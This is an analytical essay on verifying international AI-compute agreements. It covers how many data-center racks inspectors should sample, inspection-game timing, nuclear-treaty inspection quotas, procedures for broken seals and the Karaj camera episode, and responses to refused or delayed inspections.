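One way to check for such a run is to account for nearly every chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a data center keep a register of what its chips do, let inspectors verify it, and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This would be demanding at the example site, where the chips provide about 883 million chip-hours a year, so the host would have to account for 99.7% of them. Repairs and idle spares alone could use up the remaining 0.3%.

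Physical inspections are planned around how long a given number of altered chips could run before inspectors have to find them.

| Altered racks | Chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 4.4 years |
| 14 | 1,008 | 115 days |
| 70 | 5,040 | 23 days |
| 280 | 20,160 | 5.7 days |

The longest safe gap between checks is the time in the last column minus the time the other parties need to confirm a finding and respond. If they need a week, a host with 70 altered racks must be checked at least every 16 days. With 14 altered racks, the gap could be about 108 days, close to the agency's three-month goal for used fuel.

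These times are calculated for the example site alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could train one model together. Five sites with 5,000 altered chips each would reach the threshold in less than five days. The parties therefore need to set the gap between inspections for all of the host's sealed hardware together, not site by site.

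Most of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations. The speed of 10^15 useful operations a second is a round number, and the actual speed depends on the chip and the software. The number of racks a host would dare to alter and the time its rivals would need to respond are both unknown. A significant quantity of plutonium is set by physics and stays roughly constant, but the computing needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. If it fell tenfold, 70 racks would need just over two days instead of 23.

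Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate such thresholds continually. They also argue that better methods help developers with many chips as well as those with few, so an agreement might only need to track the most advanced models rather than every model above a fixed level of ability. That would make a moving threshold easier to accept. Even so, the inspection schedule probably needs to be reviewed at least once a year.

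### How many racks to examine

Suppose that a site has *N* racks, that the host has altered *r* of them, and that inspectors examine *n* chosen at random. A particular altered rack escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *r* escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. If the parties will accept a probability *b* of missing every altered rack, the sample has to be about

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*r*)).

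The IAEA uses this formula for nuclear material and rounds the result up. It calculates *r* by dividing the amount it wants to detect by the average amount in each item. If the custodians want to detect 1,000 altered chips and each rack holds 72, *r* is 13.9, which rounds up to 14. With 1,400 racks and a 10% chance of a miss, *n* rounds up to 213, so inspectors would have to examine about 15% of the racks.

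If the host has altered only one rack, the same 213 examinations have a 15% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 90% would take 1,260 examinations, which is nearly the whole site. Random inspection is a poor defense against a violation that needs only one rack, so the custodians have to rely on the network taps, the limits on outgoing data and the cameras instead.

Multiplying the number of altered items by the fraction sampled gives the number of altered items an average sample would contain. For small fractions, an average of one gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, 2.3 gives 90%, and 4.6 gives 99%. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing a random 1 in 1,000 of the finished chips fitted with verification hardware. They calculate that this would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, since the average sample would contain one. The chance for a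 batch of 100 would be less than 10%. Testing at the factory can therefore protect against bad production runs, but a sample of that size would be unlikely to catch a host that alters a few dozen chips later.

It also matters whether inspectors sample pods or racks. Fourteen altered racks could all stand in two pods. If inspectors sampled whole pods and checked only the passive seals on the doors, they would need to check 120 of the 175 pods for a 90% chance of including at least one of those two. Sampling individual racks avoids this problem, because a rack's chance of selection is the same wherever it stands. Inspectors don't need to sample electronic seals, because they can read all 175 every day.

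So far the inspector has recognized every altered rack in the sample. If inspectors instead recognize one with probability *d*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a miss becomes about

(1 − *d* × *n*/*N*)^*r*.

If inspectors overlook half of the altered racks they examine, the 213 examinations have only a 67% chance of catching a host with 14 altered racks, and raising that to 90% takes about 425. If they overlook nine in ten, even examining all 1,400 racks gives only a 77% chance. Johnston and Warner's specialists did no better than chance at spotting tampered packages, a problem that training or better instruments would do more to fix than a larger sample. A host that had practiced on replicas might also have found an alteration that inspectors never recognize, in which case *d* is zero for every rack.

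### Two racks a day

The sample size and the time limit are linked because altering more racks lets a host finish sooner but also makes each random draw more likely to select an altered rack. The last column shows the sample size divided by the time available.

| Altered racks | Racks to examine for a 90% chance | Time available | Racks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 4.4 years | 0.8 |
| 14 | 213 | 115 days | 1.9 |
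| 70 | 46 | 23 days | 2.0 |
| 280 | 12 | 5.7 days | 2.1 |

The custodians don't have to guess how many racks the host would alter, because the required inspection rate is always about two racks a day unless only one rack is altered. If they examine two racks every day, drawn from all 1,400, a host has about a 10% chance of reaching 10^25 operations undetected, whether it works slowly with 14 altered racks or quickly with 280. On average, they would find an altered rack after 50 days in the first case and two and a half days in the second.

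The rate depends on the other guesses. If inspectors overlook half of the altered racks, they need to examine four a day. If the threshold is 10^24 operations, they need to examine 20 a day, which is probably more than a working data center could tolerate. The calculation also assumes that an altered rack stays altered until inspectors examine it.

### Fixed, random and unannounced visits

A host that knows when inspectors are coming can remove its alterations before they arrive. Suppose it sometimes runs a hidden cable between two pods for three days at a time and can take it out within a few hours. Inspectors will never see the cable if they come every tenth day on a published schedule, or if they come on random dates, once in ten days on average, but give 24 hours' notice. If they come on the same random dates without notice, they have about a 26% chance of catching the cable each time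 the host uses it, and a 78% chance of catching it at least once in five uses.

Random inspection dates are of little use if the host gets enough notice to remove evidence of a violation. To address this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could log when they lose power, and the host would have to explain each interruption. Inspectors can find lasting evidence on a later visit, but the violation may be complete by then.

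Nuclear agreements allow all three kinds of visit. According to the IAEA, a routine inspection normally requires at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. The agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice. By 2014, arrangements for unannounced inspections covered 50 facilities in 23 states, including three recognized nuclear powers. The agency says random schedules cover more material and deter more cheating.

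Two of its methods would work well in data centers. At plants that make reactor fuel, the operator regularly sends details of its stock and deliveries to a secure electronic mailbox and can't change them later. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the plant with the latest entry. The host of the example site could file each day's repairs and serial numbers in the same way, committing itself to an account before it knew which racks the inspectors would choose.

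The other method comes from centrifuge plants, where the arrangement of the machines is secret. Inspectors can enter the machine halls at short notice a limited number of times, under rules that protect the design. A data hall poses a similar problem, and the host might accept surprise visits more readily if inspectors could carry only agreed instruments.

Inspectors may also need to visit several sites at once. The IAEA sometimes does this to stop states from "borrowing" material from one plant to fill a gap at another. A host with two data centers could similarly move compliant racks to whichever one was about to be inspected.

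### A small inspection game

Mathematicians have studied such contests, known as inspection games, since the early 1960s. In one of the first, from 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation gave the inspector fewer visits than there are periods in which the host can cheat. The smallest version has two months, one visit and a host that can cheat at most once. The host can see whether the visit has already happened. It scores 1 if it cheats undetected, −1 if it is caught and 0 if it stays honest.

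| | Host cheats in month one | Host waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit in month one | −1 | 1 |
| Inspectors save the visit | 1 | 0 |

The upper right entry is 1 because the inspectors have already used their visit, so the host can cheat safely in month two. The lower right entry is 0 because the host knows that inspectors will come in month two and so stays honest.

Let *q* be the probability that inspectors visit in month one. On average, the host scores (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, if it cheats at once, and *q* if it waits. Inspectors minimize the larger of these scores by making them equal, at *q* = 1/3. The host can then expect to score 1/3 whichever it chooses. If the visit were fixed, the host would score 1 by cheating in the other month. Randomizing removes two-thirds of the host's advantage, but it can still expect to gain by cheating.

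The remaining advantage comes from the host knowing when the inspectors have used their visit. If they instead toss a coin at the start of each month and visit when it lands heads, they still make one visit on average over the two months, but sometimes none or two. The host can then learn nothing about month two from a visit in month one, and cheating in either month earns it 0 on average, no more than honesty does. If the chance of a visit is even slightly above one half, the host loses on average by cheating.

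Inspectors at the example site should therefore return racks to the draw after examining them. If they worked through all 1,400 before repeating any, the host could safely alter a rack they had just examined.

Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, who wrote much of the later work on nuclear inspection games, also studied games in which the host tries to make a violation last as long as possible before detection. If a site has a full inspection at the end of each year and one extra visit that always comes at midyear, the host can start cheating the day after the extra visit and continue for six months until the full inspection.

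A random date does not help against a host that sees the inspectors arrive and can start at once. The host can run from the first day of the year until the visit, or from the visit until the end of the year. The two periods add up to 12 months, so one of them must average at least six. If the host can't tell whether the extra check has happened, a well-chosen random date cuts the longest average run to about 4.4 months (12 divided by *e*, roughly 2.72).

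Keeping a check secret is therefore useful in itself. The host will notice two inspectors pulling trays out of a rack, but the inspectors can keep secret which camera recordings they have reviewed and which seal photographs they have compared closely.

Someone also has to choose which racks to inspect. If the rival chose them, the host would suspect it of picking the pods with the most interesting secrets. If the secretariat chose them alone, a bribed official could warn the host. Each custodian could instead lock in a secret number the night before. In the morning they would reveal the numbers, add them up and use the remainder after dividing by 1,400 to select a rack. As long as one custodian chose its number at random and kept it secret, nobody could have controlled the result or known it in advance.

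### How much detection is enough to deter

A penalty deters cheating only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. The table below shows the tradeoff between penalty and chance of detection for a host with 14 altered racks. The first three rows use the IAEA's detection levels.

| Chance of detection | Racks to examine | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 5 times the gain |
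| 50% | 68 | 2 times the gain |
| 90% | 213 | 1.1 times the gain |
| 99% | 393 | 1.01 times the gain |

Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% takes another 180 examinations and hardly changes the penalty required. If the other states can credibly threaten a penalty of more than twice the gain, 68 examinations are enough to deter this host. States that doubt they would impose so severe a penalty should inspect more, because a higher chance of detection lets them deter with a milder one.

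Repeating a smaller sample can also give a high chance of detection. Three rounds of 68 examinations each, spread over the 115 days that 14 racks would need, have an 87.5% chance of finding at least one altered rack. That takes 204 examinations, about as many as a single round of 213, and the first round alone has a 50% chance of finding an altered rack.

The weak point is that nobody can measure what a violator gains. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that it should rise with the agency's ability to detect violations. A 20% chance of sanctions might deter a government that sees a secret model as a modest commercial advantage. A government that expects the model to give it lasting military superiority may think the gain is larger than any penalty its rivals would impose, in which case even certain detection would not deter it. Inspections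 can still give the rivals warning, and for that purpose the time to detection matters more than the overall probability of detection.

### Quotas in the missile treaties

The nuclear powers negotiated the number of inspections they would accept from each other rather than setting it by formula. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places with only undeployed ones.

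| | 1987 missile treaty | New START | Example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit counts | Visits to bases and support sites | Visits to bases and other sites | Racks examined |
| Number a year | 20, then 15, then 10 | 18 | 730 |
| Who chooses the target | The inspecting state | The inspecting state | A joint random draw |

The quotas were small because missiles are large, few and hard to rebuild in secret. Satellites could watch many of them, and the treaties required the two sides to exchange detailed data. Under New START, inspectors at a missile base could select one deployed missile and count its warheads. If a tenth of all missiles had carried undeclared warheads, inspectors choosing ten at random would have had a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. This may well have been enough for a side that also had spies and satellites.

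A quota reassures the host by capping the number of visits it must accept. But it has the same flaw as Dresher's game, because a host that has received its last visit of the year is safe until January. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by letting inspectors carry over a few unused visits, or by setting an average over several years instead of a yearly total. Challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation, should not count against the quota, or the inspecting party would have to save visits for an emergency that might never come.

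Visits also depend on politics. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. In the meantime, each side had to rely on satellites, intelligence and, until 2023, exchanged data. A schedule for AI hardware should therefore specify which instruments keep running if visits stop.

### Inspector-days and cost

At the example site, two teams, each with one person from the secretariat and one from the rival, carry out the monthly openings during the day. A third team of two examines the two racks chosen at random that day, spending about half a day on each. Outside working hours, one inspector from the secretariat stays on duty for emergencies and can make unannounced rounds.

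| Task | People on duty each day | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly openings | 4 | 1,460 |
| Close examination of two random racks | 2 | 730 |
| Evening and night duty | 2 | 730 |
| Total | 8 | 2,920 |

If each inspector works 220 shifts a year, this takes about 13 people. At an assumed $2,000 per inspector-day for pay, housing and travel, they would cost $5.8 million a year. If the hardware cost $40,000 a chip, including the racks and network, it was worth about $4 billion when new, so the inspectors would cost about 0.15% of that each year. Training, laboratories and headquarters staff could multiply this cost, but even five times as much would be less than 1% a year. Over several years, however, spending at that higher rate would exceed the 1% of hardware cost that Cankaya considers ideal for the whole system.

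The host also loses computing time. Examining a randomly chosen rack means opening its pod, and if the pod is offline for four hours each time, two examinations a day lose 4,608 chip-hours. That is only 0.2% of the site's capacity, but at an assumed $3 per chip-hour it comes to $5 million a year, nearly as much as the inspectors cost. Technicians could replace failed trays while the pod is open, which would recover some of the loss.

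Finding enough inspectors may be harder than finding the money. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest, on 3,136 verifications. The example site alone would need slightly more than a fifth as many inspector-days, so five such sites would slightly exceed the agency's entire field effort that year. In 2024 the IAEA carried out just over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two each.

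Most nuclear facilities need far less inspection than the example site because their contents stay in place. The IAEA's standard agreement caps routine inspections of a sealed store at 50 inspector-days a year, and the example site needs 58 times that. Half of its total comes from the monthly openings, so more reliable hardware would save more inspector time than a smaller random sample would. If pods needed opening only every two months, the site would save 730 inspector-days a year, as many as the random examinations take.

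The total leaves out the extra inspections that follow an anomaly. The agency generally accepts a false alarm rate of about 1% in its statistical tests. If close examinations of racks had the same rate, an honest host would face about seven false alarms a year.

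## What to do when a seal is found broken

Some seals will break without tampering, adding to the false alarms from random examinations. A technician's cart can snag a loop of fiber, and a plastic housing can crack with age. A clumsy intruder could cause the same damage, so the custodians need a procedure that preserves the evidence until they know what happened. The procedure below is for breaks that nobody authorized or reported. Repairs and emergencies have separate rules.

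### The first three weeks

The deadlines in the table are suggestions for the example site, counted from the moment someone notices the break.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Keep everyone away from the pod, with people from two custodians watching it |
| 30 minutes | Notify all three custodians and lock the camera recordings against deletion |
| 2 hours | Photograph the seals, their loops and every visible side of the pod |
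| 24 hours | Compare the damage with repair logs and video, then remove the seal under joint custody and attach a temporary one |
| 72 hours | Recheck the contents if no other device reliably covered the opening, then reseal the pod |
| 10 days | Receive the first laboratory's report |
| 17 days | Receive the second laboratory's report |
| 21 days | Close the case or escalate it |

The last deadline is based on the earlier calculation that a host with 70 altered racks could perform 10^25 operations in 23 days. A hidden training run could therefore finish within the 60 days that the IAEA usually has after an inspection to send the state its results, including any discrepancies and whether inspectors have resolved them.

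At night the only outside inspector on duty works for the secretariat, so a host official has to be the second person at the pod until the rival's representative arrives. The duty inspector should call the rival directly, not through the host. The photographs need to cover the whole pod because an intruder may have gone in through a panel and damaged the seal only incidentally.

The time needed to search the video depends on the type of seal. An electronic seal records when the light in its fiber stopped, so inspectors can go straight to the right few minutes. A passive seal shows only that it was broken sometime after the last check. If that check was 30 days ago, each camera has 720 hours of video, which takes 12 hours to watch at 60 times normal speed.

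Two laboratories should examine the seal because neither rival will trust a verdict from the other's experts alone. The IAEA has its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, and a network of qualified ones in member states. A seal can't be divided between laboratories as a uranium sample can, so the first laboratory should use only methods that leave it unchanged, such as microscopes and X-rays, and the second should repeat them. Any test that involves cutting the seal can wait until staff from both laboratories are present. The secretariat could also send each laboratory a few decoys, some broken by accident and some opened and repaired by a test team, to detect a laboratory that calls every broken seal an attack.

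### Who runs the machines and who pays

One strict precedent is to keep machines sealed until inspectors can monitor them. In April 2022 Iran moved equipment for making centrifuge parts to a new location at Natanz. The IAEA (2022) reported that the machines stayed under its seals, and therefore idle, until inspectors had installed cameras there and then removed the seals.

Applying that rule to every broken seal would be expensive at a data center. A pod that stands idle for a day loses 13,824 chip-hours, worth about $41,000 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. It seems reasonable to let the host keep running the pod if another seal and a camera covered the same opening throughout. Otherwise the host should disconnect the data lines but leave the power on, because switching the chips off would erase their working memory, which may contain evidence.

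The recheck then has to be quick. A team of two needs half a day to examine a rack closely, so the site's three daytime teams could finish a pod's eight racks in a day and a half, though they would have to postpone about nine monthly openings. If they missed the 72-hour deadline even though the host had given them full access, the host could reconnect the pod under temporary seals. This would limit the host's loss to at most about $124,000.

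Whoever caused the damage should pay for the lost computing and the investigation. The rival would pay if its seal was defective, and the host if its technician drove a cart into the pod. When nobody can establish the cause, the parties could split the bill. The host could profit from breaking seals on idle pods if the rival always paid, and the rival would have little reason to supply sturdy seals if the host always did.

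### Damaged, missing or simply unreadable

A broken loop is only one of the things an inspector may find.

| Finding | Likely innocent cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged seal | Impact, strain or age | The pod's other seals, and video of anyone nearby |
| Missing seal | Someone forgot to attach it, or detached it without making a record | Video of the last closing, and the count of issued and returned seals |
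| Wrong identity | Staff swapped two seals or mistyped a number | Whether the expected seal is on a neighboring pod |
| Failed reader | Flat battery, dirty lens or software fault | The same seal, with a spare reader |
| Camera gap | Power, storage or network fault | The camera's own status reports, and every seal in its view |

A failed reader provides no evidence about the seal's condition, so the case is closed if a tested spare reader shows that the seal is intact. A gap in the camera footage is also minor if all the seals in the camera's view are intact.

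The agreement should treat a missing seal as more serious than a damaged one, because a missing seal leaves the laboratories with nothing to examine. If it treated the two alike, an intruder who damaged a seal while trying to open it would do best to take it away. A seal whose random pattern doesn't match the recorded one is more serious still, if inspectors cannot trace the mismatch to a mix-up. Accidents such as a cart collision or a coolant leak don't turn one random pattern into another, so the most likely remaining explanation is a counterfeit.

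The custodians could sort cases into three grades. In a *fault*, one device failed but another covered the same opening throughout. Inspectors replace the failed device and leave the pod closed until its next monthly opening. In a *gap*, nothing reliable covered the opening for some period, so inspectors recheck the contents. *Suspected tampering* requires evidence that accidents rarely leave, such as a counterfeit seal, an altered tray or erased video. These cases go to the governments at once, without waiting for the laboratories.

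The IAEA also grades its findings. Anything that needs clarification or follow-up is a safeguards implementation issue. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within a plant's records, or between the records and what inspectors or their devices detect. An issue becomes a possible anomaly if it might result from a diversion or if it hinders the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Evidence of tampering with a seal qualifies, and so does a refusal of access. Because the definition includes problems that only hinder a conclusion, an honest state can have a possible anomaly after a fire destroys a camera. The state must also file a special report if seals or cameras unexpectedly stop working as agreed, and the agency can carry out a special inspection to verify the report.

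### Accidents as cover

Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling faults from cheating. When a technical check fails, the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or inspection software that misclassified an unusual case. A host that cheats can blame such a malfunction, but if the inspecting party treats every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident prewar assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

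The effect on deterrence is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the probability that the other states correctly blame the host once they have detected an opening. Cheating then fails to pay only when

*p* × *a* × *C* > *G*.

If a violation has a 90% chance of being detected, the penalty must be 1.1 times the host's gain to deter it. If the host can escape punishment in four out of five detected cases by explaining them away, the penalty must be 5.6 times the gain.

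To see how many accidents might provide such cover, suppose that the custodians sealed each of the 1,400 racks separately, and that 0.5% of seals fail by accident every year. One seal per rack would produce 7 false alarms a year (1,400 × 0.005), and two would produce 14. If failures are independent, both seals on the same rack would fail in the same year about once in 29 years (1,400 × 0.005² = 0.035 times a year). If inspectors check every seal monthly and replace the broken ones, both seals would have to fail in the same month, which would happen about once in 340 years.

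A second seal doubles the number of false alarms but makes most of them harmless, since the other seal is still intact. Both seals are very unlikely to break by coincidence, so if they do, inspectors should look for a common cause, such as a leak, a collision or a bad batch of seals, or for a deliberate opening. At the example site, 525 seals on pods would produce two or three accidental breaks a year at the same failure rate. The custodians also attach or close seals about 6,300 times a year during monthly openings, so one mistake per thousand closings would add about six more breaks a year.

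Bayes' rule turns such rates into the probability that a particular break was deliberate:

P(cheating | finding) = P(finding | cheating) × P(cheating) / P(finding).

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the host opens one of the 1,400 racks during the year. If the host opens a rack, there is a 30% chance that it visibly breaks one of the two seals and a 20% chance that it breaks both. Suppose also that a single accident breaks both seals on a rack once in ten years. For events this rare, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a finding came from cheating as approximately the number of such findings expected from cheating divided by the number expected from all causes.

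| Finding | Expected per year from accidents | Expected per year from cheating | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seal broken | 14 | 0.015 | 0.1% |
| Both seals broken | 0.135 | 0.010 | 7% |
| Both broken, with an unexplained camera gap | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 88% |

For the last row, we assume that the break falls within a camera gap in half of deliberate openings but in only 0.5% of accidents. A single broken seal is almost certainly accidental, two broken seals warrant a thorough search, and two seals broken during a camera gap look like an attack.

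The 88% probability of cheating depends on the camera failing independently of the seals. If half of the shared accidents also disabled the camera, the probability would fall to 9%. Mounting the cameras away from the pods, with their own power supply, therefore makes it easier both to detect a break and to tell whether cheating or an accident caused it.

The probabilities also depend on how much the rival already distrusted the host. A rival that put the chance of an opening at 50% instead of 5% would conclude that a double break had a 43% chance of being deliberate. Evidence alone may not reconcile the two estimates. The agreement should therefore tie each response to something everyone can observe, such as two broken seals on one pod, and not to anyone's estimate of the host's guilt.

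### A budget for faults

The parties could agree in advance on how many accidental breaks to tolerate in a year. If accidents break an average of 14 seals a year, an honest host has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 23, so 23 would be a natural limit.

This limit does little on its own to detect tampering. If the host opens 14 racks and breaks one seal on half of them, the expected total rises from 14 to 21, but the chance of exceeding the limit of 23 is still only 28%. In an average year, the host could break nine seals and stay within the limit. Inspectors therefore have to investigate every break, and use the limit only to decide when the seals themselves need replacing or the host needs more frequent checks. The limit for double breaks and counterfeit seals should be zero.

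Setting the limit also requires a reliable estimate of the accident rate. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them. A one-year trial with 525 seals would be too small, because if three failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.7%. Fifty failures among 10,000 seals would narrow the range to roughly 0.4–0.7%. Some of the trial should take place outside the host's territory, because a host that secretly damaged seals during the trial would get a higher limit later.

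Cankaya proposes a fault budget to protect the host. When an inspector's device is supposed to return an agreed result, a deliberate malfunction can leak one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty-three such faults could leak 23 bits, which is far too little to copy a model but perhaps enough to reveal which pods run a military project. Seals create a similar risk, because a rival that could make its own seals fail on command could choose which pod its inspectors examined next. The custodians should therefore count failures separately for each supplier and investigate any supplier whose seals keep failing on the most sensitive pods.

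### How nuclear inspectors close a gap

The IAEA can do much of its remeasuring without opening anything. Inspectors identify the isotopes in a container from their gamma rays, and estimate the amount of plutonium from the rate at which neutrons arrive in near-simultaneous groups. Used reactor fuel makes the water around it glow blue, so inspectors can check it from above the storage pool. For higher precision, they take a sample to a laboratory.

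These methods show whether any material is missing, but they cannot reconstruct an activity that nobody recorded. The IAEA had to accept this limit in Iran, where it lost track of how many centrifuge parts a workshop had made.

### The missing footage from Karaj

The workshop, in Karaj, made rotor tubes and bellows for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The IAEA had four cameras there. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency access to the recordings, but under a temporary understanding the cameras kept running and the recordings stayed in Iran. The agency hoped to recover them later and fill in the missing months.

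On June 23, 2021, an incident at the site damaged some of the equipment. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called it a terrorist attack (Tollast, *UN 'categorically rejects' Iranian claim it helped sabotage nuclear site*, 2021). Iran took the cameras down. The agency asked to examine them in July and again in August, according to *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a 2021 report to its board. Inspectors finally saw them on September 4, 73 days after the incident. They found one camera destroyed, one severely damaged and two apparently intact. They recovered and sealed the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

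Replacing the cameras took even longer. On September 12 Iran agreed to let inspectors service the agency's equipment and change the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals. It let them do so everywhere except Karaj, where it turned inspectors away on September 26, according to a later IAEA report (September 2021). They tried twice more in October without success, according to *Iran’s Failure to Cooperate with the IAEA is Raising Tensions*, by the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit. Meanwhile, Iran suggested that the agency might have played a part in the sabotage, which the IAEA categorically denied. In mid-December the two sides agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials would first examine a sample camera with inspectors present, and that the agency would install new cameras before the end of the month (IAEA, 2021).

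By then the workshop had gone about six months without working cameras. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* cites officials quoted in *The Wall Street Journal* who said the workshop had made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August. The IAEA could not confirm this. The association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that the IAEA's Director General doubted the missing storage unit had simply vanished and hoped Iran would produce it.

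In a June 2022 report in the same series, the agency wrote that the lost data made it impossible to regain full continuity of knowledge of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. It could still have checked whether Iran's declarations were consistent with everything else it knew. But Iran had the agency's remaining cameras of this kind removed that month, and the agency thought that even this weaker check would no longer be possible after an interruption of more than three to four weeks.

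In another report in the series, from September 2025, the IAEA concluded that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors and bellows. It had also lost track of the uranium after the attacks that June, but it described this as an urgent problem rather than a permanent loss. The attacks had destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop. By June 2026, the agency could give no information on how many centrifuges Iran had, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

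A data center could avoid some of this delay. The rule that nobody may move a damaged device before inspectors have photographed it would apply to cameras as well as seals. Each recording should have a second copy in another building on the site. If the cameras also sent a hash of each recording to all three custodians, nobody could later substitute a doctored copy undetected. The custodians could keep spare cameras on site under their joint seals and let the host take apart identical units before any incident to look for hidden functions. Replacing a camera could then take a day instead of six months.

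Better logistics might not have established who was to blame. Cankaya wants an investigation procedure that always attributes a problem to either technical error or malice. That is probably too much to expect when, as at Karaj, the decisive evidence has disappeared and the host controls the site. The agreement needs a third verdict, "unresolved", with consequences that do not depend on blame. After an unresolved gap, the host might have to accept new cameras and twice as many random examinations for a year. A host that knew this in advance would have less to gain from making evidence disappear, and an innocent host could accept the extra checks without admitting fault.

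### What remeasuring can restore for computers

A data center resembles the Karaj workshop more than a uranium store, because the inspecting party mainly wants to know what the machines have been making. The problem is somewhat worse at a data center, because inspectors might one day find and count the workshop's rotor tubes, whereas a secretly trained model is a file that fits on a portable drive.

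If a recheck finds no tampering, the parties can still trust a pod's hardware from that day on. The recheck does not rule out earlier tampering, because a technician could have added a cable and removed it two weeks later.

Cankaya's design partly makes up for the lack of material that inspectors can weigh. After a gap, the rival can pick a random sample of the hashes recorded by the network taps and demand the underlying data. The host enters that data into a secure facility on its own premises. Computers belonging to each side then repeat the declared calculation and compare the results.

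A check fails outright if the host cannot supply data that match a hash. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the host may have misdescribed the work or there may be a technical fault. They also have to investigate if the two sides' computers give different results, and in that case no result leaves the facility.

This works only if the taps captured all the traffic. At the example site the pod's seals also protect the taps, so the break that creates the gap also casts doubt on the taps. An intruder could have run a cable around a tap, leaving its hashes accurate but incomplete. Giving each tap its own small sealed cover would let inspectors confirm that nobody had tampered with the tap, but they would still depend on cameras to rule out a temporary cable.

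The parties can calculate an upper limit on any computation they cannot reconstruct, because chips can do only so much in a given time. A pod that goes unwatched for 30 days has at most 414,720 unverified chip-hours, about 15% of the 2.8 million needed for 10^25 operations. If the parties can account for 90% of the pod's capacity over that month by repeating its calculations, 41,472 chip-hours remain unverified, or about 1.5% of the threshold. Readings from a power meter outside the pod could reduce the figure further by showing when the chips were idle.

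The custodians could keep a running total of these unverified chip-hours and assume that the host used all of them to break the agreement. Seven unexplained months, each affecting one pod, would push the total over the threshold. The total should cover all of the host's sealed sites. Counting chip-hours is much less useful against small violations, such as smuggling out a finished model, because even a short gap could be long enough for one.

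## What to do when an inspection is refused or delayed

Inspectors can recount chips, compare photographs and repeat calculations only if the host lets them in. When it doesn't, they should first record exactly how they were obstructed. Waiting three hours for a key and being turned back at the gate by soldiers both prevent an inspector from seeing the pod, but they call for different responses.

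### Six kinds of obstruction

The deadlines below are suggestions for a single pod at the example site. They run from when inspectors ask to enter, except those for withdrawal and safety objections.

| Obstruction | What the inspecting party records | Substitute the host may offer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Who refused, when, and the reason given | None | 1 hour, for a senior official to confirm or reverse it |
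| Delay | Promised and actual times, and what inspectors could see meanwhile | A joint watch on the closed pod, with its data lines disconnected | 24 hours |
| Partial access | The racks or instruments withheld, and the question left open | A partly covered view, a single inspector, or host staff handling the instrument | 24 hours, to answer the open question |
| Rejection of an inspector | The name, the reason if any, and whether the person was on the approved list | Another person from the same custodian's list | 2 hours |
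| Safety objection | The hazard, and the readings that support it | Live video and seal readings, then a joint safety check | 4 hours after the check finds the pod safe |
| Open withdrawal | The date of the notice, the last inventory and the state of every seal | Instruments left running | The end of the notice period |

An obstruction that lasts past its deadline counts as a refusal. Otherwise a host could keep inspectors out for weeks with a series of small excuses. Inspectors should also record how long they wait on ordinary days. If the usual wait is ten minutes, a five-hour wait at pod 88 stands out, and so does a host that is slow only when the random draw selects certain pods.

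Inspectors need a way to test a host's safety objection without relying on its word. If the host's own technicians are working in the pod, it is safe enough for inspectors with the same training and equipment. If nobody is inside, a joint safety check should begin within a day, and a host that blocks it has refused access.

Withdrawal differs from the rest because the host says openly that it is leaving, and it may have a legal right to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Three months is far too long a warning period for computing, since the example site could perform 10^25 operations in 28 hours. The notice period is useful only if the seals, taps and visits continue until it ends.

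### How long a delay could hide a reopened rack

Suppose the host has secretly opened a rack, replaced its trays with altered ones and kept the originals. Inspectors then ask to see the rack. At an assumed 15 minutes per tray, a crew could put all 27 originals back in just under seven hours. Reconnecting the coolant, removing stray cables and dealing with the passive seals might take two more, so the rack could look normal again after about nine hours. If the host had only added a cable, two hours might be enough.

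The host could use those nine hours to hide what was in the rack, but might not be able to hide that someone had opened it. Once the electronic seal has sent its record of the opening to the other custodians, the host can't retract it. Delay therefore helps the host most when the electronic seal and the cameras have both failed, which is also when inspectors most need access.

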